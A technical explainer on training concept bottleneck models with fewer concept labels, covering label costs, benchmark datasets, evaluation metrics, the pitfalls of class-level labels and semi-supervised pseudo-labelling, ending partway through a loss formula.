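# Training concept bottleneck models with fewer concept labels

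## What are concept labels for, and what do they cost?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts a list of properties that people named in advance, such as "black back" or "white belly". It then predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those properties and nothing else. The properties are called concepts, and the list is the bottleneck, since anything the model uses from the image has to pass through it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an idea from face and animal recognition systems of 2009. The design is attractive because a person can read the list. A radiologist can see that a model graded a knee as arthritic partly because it predicted a bone spur, and can overrule it if the spur is an artefact of the x-ray.

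An ordinary image classifier learns from images paired with task labels, which are the classes to predict. A CBM also needs concept labels, each recording whether one concept is present or absent in one example. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that concept labels from experts are expensive to collect and seldom available in applications. This problem motivates most of the research on cheaper training.

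### A bird, step by step

Take a photograph of a magpie in deep shade, and a toy CBM with three concepts, two species and made-up numbers. The concept predictor, usually written g, maps the photograph to a probability for each concept: 0.9 for "black back", 0.2 for "white belly" and 0.3 for "long tail". The label predictor, f, maps those three numbers to a score for each species. It is usually a single linear layer, so each score is a weighted sum:

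- crow = 3 × black back − 2 × white belly − long tail = 2.0
- magpie = black back + 2 × white belly + long tail = 1.6

The model answers "crow", and we can see that this is because g failed to detect the white belly. A birdwatcher can set "white belly" to 1 by hand and rerun f. The scores become 0.4 for the crow and 3.2 for the magpie, so the model correctly answers "magpie". Correcting a concept at test time is called an intervention.

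Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. One can train f on the true concept labels, independently of g. One can train g first and then train f on its outputs. Or one can train both together on a joint loss:

loss = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here x is the photograph, y its task label and cⱼ the label for concept j. For yes/no concepts each L is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. For the magpie all three concept labels are 1, so the concept terms are 0.11, 1.61 and 1.20, together 2.92. The two species scores translate into a probability of 0.40 for "magpie", which makes the task term 0.91. With λ = 1, about three quarters of the loss comes from the concepts. With λ = 0.01 it is about 3%, and training has little reason to repair the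 belly as long as the species comes out right. (A real model has many more concepts in the sum, so their share is larger. Some later work, such as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, divides the sum by the number of concepts, and values of λ from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.)

Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knee x-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and reports that its results depend heavily on them. In the x-ray experiments, the task is to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and correcting just two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, putting in the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. The scores in its bottleneck no longer matched the concepts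 they were named after. So concept labels tie each score to its named concept, which task labels alone do not do.

Concept labels can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. On the x-rays, a CBM trained in sequence matched an ordinary network while using about a quarter of the data. Koh and colleagues found little of this benefit on birds, where the bottleneck also made the model slightly less accurate. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of test birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

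Much of the later work changes one part of the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. For each concept, a CEM computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes p × present + (1 − p) × absent to the label predictor. To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The vectors give the label predictor more information than single scores would when the concept list is incomplete.

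A pretrained backbone is a network that has already learned general image features from a large collection such as ImageNet. The concept predictor builds on these features. Koh and colleagues used a pretrained backbone for both tasks. Caltech, which hosts the bird photographs, warns that they overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. A vision-language model (VLM), such as CLIP, turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared embedding space, where an image should lie close to the phrases that fit it. The closeness of a photograph to the phrase "a bird with a white belly" can then serve as a rough concept score without human labeling.

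### The label table

Concept labels form a table with one row per example and one column per concept. In the toy case it might look like this, with a dot for each judgement that nobody has made:

| Photograph | Task label | Black back | White belly | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | magpie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | magpie | 1 | · | 1 |
| 3 | crow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | crow | · | · | · |

Full supervision fills every cell of the table, leaving no dots. There are several ways to economise. One is to leave whole rows empty, as with photograph 4, and let the model learn what it can from the unlabelled images. Another is to drop columns, which shortens the list of concepts. A third is to leave scattered cells empty, as with photograph 2, or to spend a fixed budget on the cells expected to improve the model most. Merging all the rows of a class into one also saves labels, but it assumes that every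 photograph of a magpie, for example, has the same labels, and photographs of a species differ. Finally, a crowd worker, a written rule or an AI model can fill the whole table instead of a specialist.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), usually shortened to CUB, is the standard bird dataset. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk described each photograph with 312 yes/no attributes, which makes 3,677,856 labels in total. The table below applies each way of saving labels to CUB. Most rows use the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept.

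| What happens to the table | Size | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,788 images × 312 attributes | 3,677,856 |
| Fewer columns | 11,788 images × 112 attributes | 1,320,256 |
| Scattered cells, one in ten | a tenth of the line above | about 132,000 |
| Fewer rows | 340 images × 112 attributes | 38,080 |
| Rows merged by class | 200 species × 112 attributes | 22,400 |
| Rules or AI models fill every cell | 11,788 images × 112 attributes | none per image |

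Debole and colleagues trained some of their comparison models on 340 fully labelled bird images, or 7% of the training set. Although that is a small share of the images, labelling them takes more judgements than labelling every concept once for each species. One method can therefore use a smaller percentage of labelled images than another but need more judgements, so it matters which measure a paper reports.

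The figure of 3.7 million labels overstates the workers' effort, because Wah and colleagues grouped the 312 attributes into 28 questions. A single answer about belly colour, for example, fills in 15 labels at once. The workers therefore answered closer to 330,000 questions. If we assume ten seconds per question, only to give a sense of scale, that comes to a little over 900 hours.

The count of 22,400 class-level cells, by contrast, understates the labelling behind them, because in CUB they were derived from the full table of per-image labels. Each per-image label came from one crowd worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed over such things as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote among the images of each species, gave every image the winning value, and kept only the attributes that at least ten species then had. Both steps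 used the per-image labels. Someone starting on a new problem would have to get the class descriptions from a field guide or an expert, and choose the attributes without that data.

None of these methods reduces the number of concept labels needed for testing. Checking whether the concept scores match their names requires trustworthy labels on images that the model has not seen. The usual split of CUB reserves about 5,800 photographs, nearly half the dataset, for testing. The need for test labels is also why researchers who study label scarcity mostly use fully labelled datasets and hide some of the labels from the model. A hospital with 300 labelled scans has to divide them between training and testing.

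### When only specialists can label

Crowd workers can tell a white belly from a black one, but they cannot tell a plaque from a nodule. Both are raised patches of skin, and they differ in whether the patch stands less than a centimetre high. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses clinical terms of this kind. Two dermatologists listed 48 concepts, and one dermatologist with six years' experience applied them to 3,230 photographs of skin disease, producing 155,040 labels. The team also labelled 656 images from a second collection.

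The effort per cell was lower than this suggests, because the dermatologist marked only the concepts that were present and the rest counted as absent. A random tenth of the images (323) had 1,082 marks, or between three and four per image. But only 22 of the 48 concepts appeared in at least 50 images, and Daneshjou and colleagues restricted their bottleneck model to those 22. If a sign occurs in 1% of patients, someone has to look through about 5,000 images to find 50 examples of it. The effort needed to label a concept therefore depends on how rare it is, and in medicine the rare signs are often the important ones.

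In the knee x-ray dataset, one of the two used in the founding paper on CBMs, some concept labels were filled in by a rule. The dataset covers 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, and radiologists assessed up to 18 concepts besides the overall grade. At least two radiologists read each x-ray for the grade, with a third to settle certain disagreements, but most concepts had only one reader. For patients who never showed clear signs of arthritis, nobody assessed most of the concepts. The researchers who prepared the data recorded those labels as zero, assuming the signs were absent. Koh and colleagues followed them, and also dropped eight concepts that were absent in at least 95% of the training data.

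Koh and colleagues suggest that a doctor who has to examine an image anyway may be able to note a few concepts with little extra work, while a new patient or scan may be expensive. When this is true, labeling more concepts in each image can be a better use of the budget than collecting more images.

### The datasets

Six datasets recur in this literature. They differ most in whether their concept labels describe individual images (instance-level labels) or whole classes (class-level labels).

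| Dataset | Content | Images | Concepts | Concept labels given per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | birds, 200 species | 11,788 | 312, often cut to 112 | image originally; class after the majority vote |
| AwA2 | mammals, 50 classes | 37,322 | 85 | class |
| WBCAtt | white blood cells, 5 types | 10,298 | 11 | image |
| 7-point | skin lesions | about 2,000, in 1,011 pairs | 7 | image pair |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | about 200,000 | 40 | image |
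| Shapes3D | computer-drawn objects | 480,000 | 6 factors | image |

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) is the clearest example of concept labels that take little work to collect. According to *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced the dataset, its 85 attributes describe 50 classes, so 4,250 judgements cover images that would need more than three million if each were labelled separately. Because the labels describe whole classes, AwA2 doesn't record which attributes are visible in a given image, so *VL-Taboo* (2022) had to estimate them with the same kind of model it was examining.

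For *WBCAtt* (Tsutsui, Pang and Wen, 2023), biomedical students labelled every cell image, researchers inspected each result, and doubtful cases went to pathologists. When different annotators repeated the work on 1,000 images, 96.1% of the labels matched. However, the students knew each cell's type while labelling it, which may have biased some answers towards what is typical of that type. WBCAtt also counts labels differently from CUB. It treats the shape of the nucleus as one label with six possible values, where CUB would count six labels. WBCAtt's 113,278 labels are therefore best compared with CUB's 330,000 questions, which makes it about a third of the size. A later extension, *WBCAtt+* (Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues, 2026), keeps 11 attributes and adds outlines of the cell parts.

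The 7-point data (Derm7pt), from Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, takes its concepts from a checklist doctors use to spot melanoma. Each case has an ordinary close-up and a magnified image of the same lesion (*GPT Fusion*), so one set of seven answers covers two pictures. For CelebA, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, paid a professional labelling company to label 40 attributes per face, more than eight million labels in all, which few projects could afford.

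Burgess and Kim (2018) released Shapes3D in *3D Shapes Dataset*. A program drew the images from every combination of six factors, such as shape, object colour and wall colour, so the concept labels are free and exact. This makes the dataset convenient for checking a method, but a poor guide to how well the method will work with human labels.

### Measuring the concepts

Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match the reference labels. It is the most natural measure, but it can mislead here because most concepts are absent from most images. A bird with a red belly, for example, does not also have a blue, white or yellow one. Debole and colleagues put the share of positive concept labels at 20% in CUB, 22% in CelebA and 14% in Shapes3D. A predictor that always answers "absent" is therefore right about 80% of the time on CUB, 78% on CelebA and 86% on Shapes3D. A model with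 85% concept accuracy on CUB makes only a quarter fewer errors than that predictor.

Koh and colleagues give a different figure for CUB, a present-to-absent ratio of about 1 to 9 "on average", which seems to imply 10% positives and a baseline of 90%. This need not conflict with an overall share of 20%, because an average of ratios gives extra weight to rare concepts. For example, two concepts that occur in 6% and 34% of images have an average share of 20%, but their ratios average close to 1 to 9. The baseline for accuracy over all cells depends on the overall share, so it is 80%.

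The same caution applies to agreement between human labellers. In SkinCon, independent dermatologists agreed with 94% of the original labels. But each image has only three or four of the 48 concepts marked, so about 93% of the cells in the label table are empty. If the 94% counts every cell, much of it is agreement that signs nobody would have expected were absent. In a separate check, a dermatologist reviewed the marks already made and accepted 97.6% of them. This check avoids the problem of empty cells but could not reveal signs that the first labeller had missed.

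The F1 score is a partial remedy. Precision is the share of "present" predictions that are correct, recall is the share of truly present concepts that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The always-absent predictor finds no present concepts, so it scores 0. Many papers instead report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". On a concept with 20% positives, the always-absent predictor gets 0 for "present" and 0.89 for "absent", for a macro F1 of 0.44. A model with a macro F1 of 0.44 on that concept therefore does no better than always predicting "absent", so readers need to know which F1 a paper reports to interpret its tables.

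The choice of metric matters when Koh and colleagues compare their CBM with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concepts from the inner layers of an ordinary bird classifier. The two look close in accuracy, at about 97% and 91%, but differ more in F1, at 0.92 and 0.77.

Accuracy and F1 depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as "present", but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, however rare the concept is. Debole and colleagues preferred it to accuracy for this reason, and because it also works for models that output similarity scores rather than probabilities.

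Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the concept is actually present. Among all the cases to which a model gives 0.7, for example, the concept should be present in about 70%. The usual method sorts predictions into bins, and the result depends on how the bins are chosen. The 2026 work by Debole and colleagues uses a cumulative version that avoids bins. Good calibration helps a person decide which concepts to check by hand, but a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which images have the concept. If 20% of images have a concept, a model that gives 0.2 to every image is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

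A CEM needs a further measure, because its label predictor takes vectors as input, and the accuracy of the accompanying probabilities doesn't show what those vectors contain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score. For each concept, it sorts the test images into clusters by their concept vectors and measures how well the clusters separate images that have the concept from those that don't. The score of one clustering is 1 − H(labels | clusters) / H(labels), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 if the cluster determines the label and 0 if it gives no information about the label. The final score is the average over all concepts and over many numbers of clusters, from two up to the number of test images. The large cluster counts raise every score, because a cluster with a single image is always pure. Even vectors with no information about the concept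 would get a score well above zero, so the measure is better suited to comparing models on the same data than to judging one model alone.

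## Can one set of labels per class replace labels for each image?

Class-level labels describe each class once and apply that description to every image in the class. For CUB, whose classes are bird species, this would reduce the number of judgements from 1.32 million to 22,400. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) estimates from the timings in the dataset that workers spent about 0.7 seconds per concept. At that speed, labelling every photograph takes 257 hours, while labelling every species takes a little over four. A judgement about a whole species needs more thought, but even at ten seconds per judgement, labelling the species would take only 62 hours.

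Class-level labels did not reduce the labeling work for CUB, because Koh and colleagues computed them from the per-image labels. Still, CUB is the dataset on which researchers have most closely studied what a model learns from class-level labels.

### What majority voting changes

Koh and colleagues gave a species every attribute that workers had marked in more than half of its photographs. If workers ticked "white belly" for 45 of 60 magpie photographs, all 60 get the label, including the 15 in which the belly was hidden or the worker overlooked it. If they ticked "long tail" for only 24, none of the 60 gets that label. Similar options can also split the vote. If workers call a species' belly red in 27 of 60 photographs and rufous in 24, neither colour reaches half, and the species gets no belly colour. Researchers still train on the labels from this vote, as in *Residual Stochastic Concept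 Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared per-class labels with per-image labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, but marking every concept absent would already give about 80% agreement. Keeping only the judgements that workers were most certain about, roughly 55% of the total, raises agreement to only 84%.

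In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the class-level label leaves out. In the rest, the worker did not mark a concept that the class-level label includes. If a fifth of the class-level labels are "present", these shares imply that workers did not mark the concept for about one in three of those labels. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap for 17 of the attributes, with the per-image label matching a "present" class-level label only 57.5% of the time.

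Some of these mismatches come from hidden body parts, some from real differences between birds of the same species, and some from workers' mistakes. We can't tell how much each contributes because only one worker labelled each photograph. Separating mistakes from real variation would require a second, independent set of labels for the same images.

### When the class settles the concept

A class-level label is right for an image if all members of the class share the concept and the image shows it. Traffic signs come close to meeting both conditions. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) describes the 43 classes of a German traffic-sign dataset by 43 concepts, such as "octagonal" and "red border". A stop sign, for example, is octagonal by regulation. Labelling by class takes 1,849 judgements instead of the more than two million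 needed to label each image, and the labels should all be correct except on damaged or partly hidden signs.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) explains the limits of class-level labels with playing cards. If the task is to name a single card, every image of the Two of Hearts has the concepts "two" and "hearts", so one description per class is enough. One description per class no longer works when the task is to name a poker hand and the concepts are the individual cards. A pair can be two fours or two kings, so no single list of cards describes all pairs.

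Medical images with the same grade can need different concept labels, just as poker hands of the same rank can contain different cards. Two knees with the same arthritis grade can differ in where the bone spurs are and how far the joint has narrowed, so Koh and colleagues kept per-image labels for their x-rays. A diagnosis that covers several stages of a disease raises the same problem, because an early case may lack most of the signs that define a late one.

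Birds lie in between. Koh and colleagues noted exceptions due to hidden parts, sex and age. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most CUB photographs and white ones in a minority. After the vote, every black tern is labelled as having black underparts. For a black tern with white underparts, the model therefore has to predict "black" to get the species right. A user who corrects the colour to match the photograph can make a correct species prediction wrong.

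Hidden parts cause similar problems at test time. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on CUB, they replaced predicted concepts with the class-level labels but set concepts that were not visible to 0. The label predictor, however, was trained on labels that give a black tern black wings even when its wings are out of sight. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing there, but they raised the species error to more than seven times its starting value.

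### The lookup shortcut

Since all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, a model can predict every concept correctly without detecting any of them in the image. It only has to identify the species and output that species' list. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to a lookup table with the species as the key.

We can estimate roughly how accurate the shortcut could be. Suppose we attach the table of class-level labels to the ordinary bird classifier of Koh and colleagues, which has an error of 17.5%, and output the labels for whichever species it picks. All 112 concepts are then right for 82.5% of the photographs. The rest get the labels of a wrong species, though usually a similar one. If we assume that these labels differ from the right ones in 20 concepts, the overall concept error is 0.175 × 20/112, or 3.1%, the same as that of Koh and colleagues' joint CBM. This match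 doesn't prove that the CBM worked this way, but it does mean that 97% concept accuracy on CUB is no evidence that a model detects bellies and wings.

A model that predicted only visible concepts should score much lower, because it would agree with the class-level labels about as often as the workers' answers do, which is 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores far above this level require the model to predict concepts typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. They also found that a CEM's predictions differed from the nearest species list by an average of only 4 concepts out of 112, while the workers' answers differ from the list for the bird's own species by about 20.

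The audit then measured how well the concepts identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues gave several classifiers the per-image labels of each test photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species in 37.5% of cases. CBMs and CEMs trained on class-level labels reach more than 70%. Class-level labels as input would make the task trivial, since each species has its own list, and replacing all of a CBM's concept predictions with them reduces its error on CUB to zero.

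A model could legitimately exceed 37.5%, which Saralajew and colleagues call the centre of a "reference band". The classifiers had to work with one worker's mistakes, whereas a model trained on thousands of photographs can average out many such mistakes. It can also output that a belly is somewhat yellow, which a yes/no label cannot express. Still, the gap between 37.5% and more than 70% is large enough to raise the question of where the additional accuracy comes from.

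Bader and colleagues tested models on birds whose attributes didn't match their species. They used an image generator to produce 38,400 pictures of familiar species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They filtered the pictures automatically and by hand, and people who checked a sample judged 98.9% of the changes correct. The models had learned both blue jays and yellow crowns from CUB, but not together. For the altered blue jay, a CBM output exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary one.

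The table gives the share of pictures in which each model detected the new attribute and the share in which it no longer predicted the old one. A model that always predicts "absent" would score 0 and 100, so the last column averages the two.

| Model and training labels | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute dropped (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level, parts trained independently | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
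| CBM, class-level, parts trained jointly | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
| CBM, per-image, parts trained independently | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| CBM, per-image, parts trained jointly | 27.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

The two CBMs with class-level labels had about 97% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs, but on the generated pictures they did worse than always giving the same answer would. Per-image labels helped only slightly. Models trained on them more often recognized that the old attribute was gone, but they also detected the new one less often, which suggests that they were mostly just more likely to predict "absent". The CEM did best, although its concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 81%. Generated pictures may confuse a model in ways that real ones would not, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap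 between the models' scores and the human score.

The shortcut also affects experiments on semi-supervised learning, because a few labelled photographs of each species then provide the concept labels for all the other photographs of that species.

### From which part of the bird?

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, gave the first signs that bird concepts were not tied to the right body parts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Saliency methods can be unreliable, as that paper notes. Heidemann and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the bill out of a photograph. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and two of the three predictions persisted when they removed the whole head.

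Saralajew and colleagues ran a controlled version of such spot checks by limiting how much of the bird each concept score could depend on. They used BagNets, networks that compute every feature from a small square patch of the image. A concept's score is the highest value that any patch produces, so one can trace each prediction to the patch that produced it. They trained the concept predictor on class-level labels alone, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

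| What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

The images measured 224 × 224 pixels, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the picture. Restricting the model to such patches removes most of the species information from the concept scores, and what remains is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that the rest came from the bird as a whole. But part of the drop must occur simply because shapes and patterns are hard to judge from small patches; the concept error more than doubles between the first row and the second. The networks also differ in more than patch size, as the audit acknowledges. With 9-pixel patches, the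 concept accuracy is below the 80% that a predictor would get by marking every concept absent, so that row is little help in understanding how birds are recognised.

The experiment covered three other routes by which species information can enter the scores:

- **Training on the task.** When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model jointly on species and concepts, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.
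- **Shared features.** Predicting all concepts from one shared set of features, instead of a separate set for each, made the 33-pixel model worse at both tasks. Separate features were therefore a requirement for usable scores here, and sharing them was not a source of extra accuracy.
- **The length of the feature vector.** In a standard CBM, a concept score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept. In a separate test, fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy but cut species accuracy from 40% to 3%.

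A CEM can also bypass its concept scores, because its label predictor receives vectors. The CEM in the audit classified the species of 76.9% of the birds correctly, but a linear classifier that received only its concept scores was correct for 69.7%. The gap was 15 points instead of 7 when the CEM was trained with per-image labels.

Saralajew and colleagues also used the patches to check where on the bird the evidence was. CUB records the position of 15 body parts in each photograph. For concepts that the 33-pixel model correctly predicted as present, they counted how often the decisive patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part. They did this for a model trained on class-level labels and one trained on per-image labels.

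| Body part the concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model predicted wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. The head is the best guide to the species, and every image of a species has the same wing and tail labels. Per-image labels weaken the link between species and concept, because some photographs of a species have the wing label and others don't. They more than doubled the score for locating the body and nearly doubled it for the wing. With both kinds of label, the model almost never located tails and legs, perhaps because they are small and often hidden.

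Blurring parts of the bird gave similar results. In the class-level model, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.14. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 when the relevant part was blurred and by about 0.02 when a random area was. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so inspecting this CEM's concept scores would have revealed almost nothing about why the prediction changed.

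### Correct labels are not enough

The bird results don't show whether the problem is wrong labels or labels that never vary within a class. Furby and colleagues separated these two possibilities with their playing-card images. Each image showed three cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version, the hands varied freely. In the class-level version, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, so a straight flush was always the Two, Three and Four of Hearts. In both versions, every label was correct and every labelled card was visible.

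Both models had a concept accuracy above 99.9%. Furby and colleagues then traced the predictions back to the pixels. In the model trained on varied hands, 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most cards lay on the card itself, but in the class-level model most concept predictions relied on the wrong cards. For instance, the Two and Four of Hearts appeared only in the straight flush, and so always together, which meant the model could not learn from the data which was which.

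The Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades were exceptions. Each occurred in two different hands and was the only card those hands had in common. This helps but doesn't guarantee success, since the same is true of the Four of Diamonds and the Three of Hearts, which the model located less well.

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest x-rays with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. For the class-level version, they kept only images with the most common combination of signs. The resulting models used much the same region of the chest for every sign, whereas a model trained on the full, varied data used different regions for different signs. The model trained on the full data did not do better on every sign. For "lung opacity", more of the class-level model's evidence fell inside the outline that radiologists had drawn,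 probably because the region it used for every sign happened to be there. Furby and colleagues recommend per-image labels, but they attribute the problem to concepts that always occur together rather than to class-level labels themselves.

Heidemann and colleagues measured how much co-occurrence a model can tolerate. They generated images of simple solids and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets) appeared together. They then tested the models on images in which the two were unrelated. The torus was always easy to recognize, but accuracy on the icosphere began to fall when the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 43% on the icosphere and still above 99% on the torus. The model had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the icosphere. This failure did not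 show on test images with the same correlation as the training data, which are the only test images most projects have.

One remedy is to give more weight to training images that contain only one of the two concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81%. With class-level labels, this remedy often can't be used, because such images exist only if some class has one concept without the other. Among the traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues could compare accuracy with and without the partner concept for only 18 of the 903 pairs. In one of these pairs, the numbers 1 and 2, erasing the 2 from a sign affected the prediction for "number 1", while erasing the 1 barely did. So a model can use the wrong evidence even when the class fixes every concept and the labels are perfect.

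### What speaks for voting

Voting is very effective at removing individual workers' random errors. If each worker independently gives the wrong answer one time in five, the majority vote over 30 photographs of a species is wrong only about once in 4,000 votes. Voting can't remove errors that many workers share, such as calling a rufous belly red, but it still makes a large practical difference because the raw CUB labels are so noisy. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports much better species accuracy with voting than without. Without voting, interventions on CUB did more harm than good, and correcting concepts in random order, or starting with the most uncertain ones, never reduced the species error.

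This benefit is partly an artefact of the test. The "corrections" in the voted version come from the species list, so each one reveals information about the right answer. A real user has the photograph but does not yet know the species.

The audit also compared models against the per-image labels, but this comparison does not show which models detect the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that CBMs and CEMs trained on class-level labels scored about 81%, slightly more than those trained on the per-image labels themselves, at about 80%. They took this as a sign that the two kinds of label describe the same attributes. But giving every photograph the class-level labels for its species would score 82% on the same test, so a model that used only the lookup shortcut would do just as well.

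The two kinds of label can be combined. An expert who describes a class could answer "always", "never" or "sometimes" for each concept, and only "sometimes" would require labels on individual images. If a tenth of the 22,400 combinations of species and attribute in CUB were "sometimes", the total would be about 154,000 judgements, less than an eighth of full labelling. The images labelled individually would also be those in which concepts vary within a class, which a model needs to learn to tell a wing from a head.

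## Can images without concept labels make up for missing ones?

Semi-supervised learning trains on all the images, even though most have no concept labels. In many fields, those images have no labels of any kind. CBM researchers usually assume an easier situation, in which the species of every bird or the diagnosis of every patient is known and only concept labels are missing. An "unlabelled" image in this literature therefore has a task label but no concept labels.

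The methods build on two older ideas. Pseudo-labelling trains a first model on the labelled images, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and then trains on those predictions as if they were human labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) describes the main risk, confirmation bias, in which a confident wrong prediction becomes training data and the next round of training reinforces it. Consistency training requires the model to make the same prediction for two altered copies of an image, such as one cropped and one blurred. This only makes sense if the alterations leave the label unchanged, and in many applications few do.

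*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bae, Shin and Lee, July 2023) was an early attempt to apply such methods to concepts. It started from standard semi-supervised methods and added a way to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. In the abstract, Bae, Shin and Lee report needing considerably fewer labels with no loss of prediction performance, but they give no figures there.

### Labels from similar images

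Two years later, *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper with the same title by Hu, Huang and colleagues, presented SSCBM, the method that later papers use for comparison. SSCBM is a CEM with an extra training signal. Images with concept labels train its concept predictor in the usual way, and all images train its label predictor because they all have task labels. For images without concept labels, SSCBM constructs two sets of pseudo-labels and trains the model to make them agree.

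The first set comes from similar images. An image encoder Ω turns each image into a feature vector, and SSCBM measures the cosine distance between an unlabelled image x and every labelled image xⱼ:

dⱼ = 1 − cos(Ω(x), Ω(xⱼ))

It picks the k nearest labelled images (k = 2 in the experiments) and averages their concept labels, with more weight on the closer ones:

wⱼ = (1/dⱼ) / Σₗ (1/dₗ)

ĉ_img = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ

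Photograph 4 in the toy label table shows a crow and has no concept labels. Its nearest labelled neighbours might be photograph 3, another crow, at a distance of 0.1, and photograph 1, a magpie, at 0.3. The inverse distances would then be 10 and 3.33, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The labels for black back, white belly and long tail are 1, 0 and 0 for the crow in photograph 3 and 1, 1 and 1 for the magpie, so the pseudo-label is 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which is close to the truth. But the magpie may be the closer neighbour if it sits on the same kind of branch in the same light as the crow in photograph 4. With the distances swapped, the pseudo-label becomes 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the model learns that this crow probably has a white belly.

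The second set of pseudo-labels comes from heatmaps. The encoder also produces a feature vector V for each position (p, q) in a grid laid over the image. SSCBM compares each of these with the CEM's vector ĉᵢ for concept i, and then averages over the grid:

Hᵢ(p, q) = cos(ĉᵢ, V(p, q))

sᵢ = average of Hᵢ over all positions

If sᵢ exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the experiments, the concept counts as present. This gives a second list, ĉ_align. The alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the two lists, and the total is

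loss = L_task + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_align

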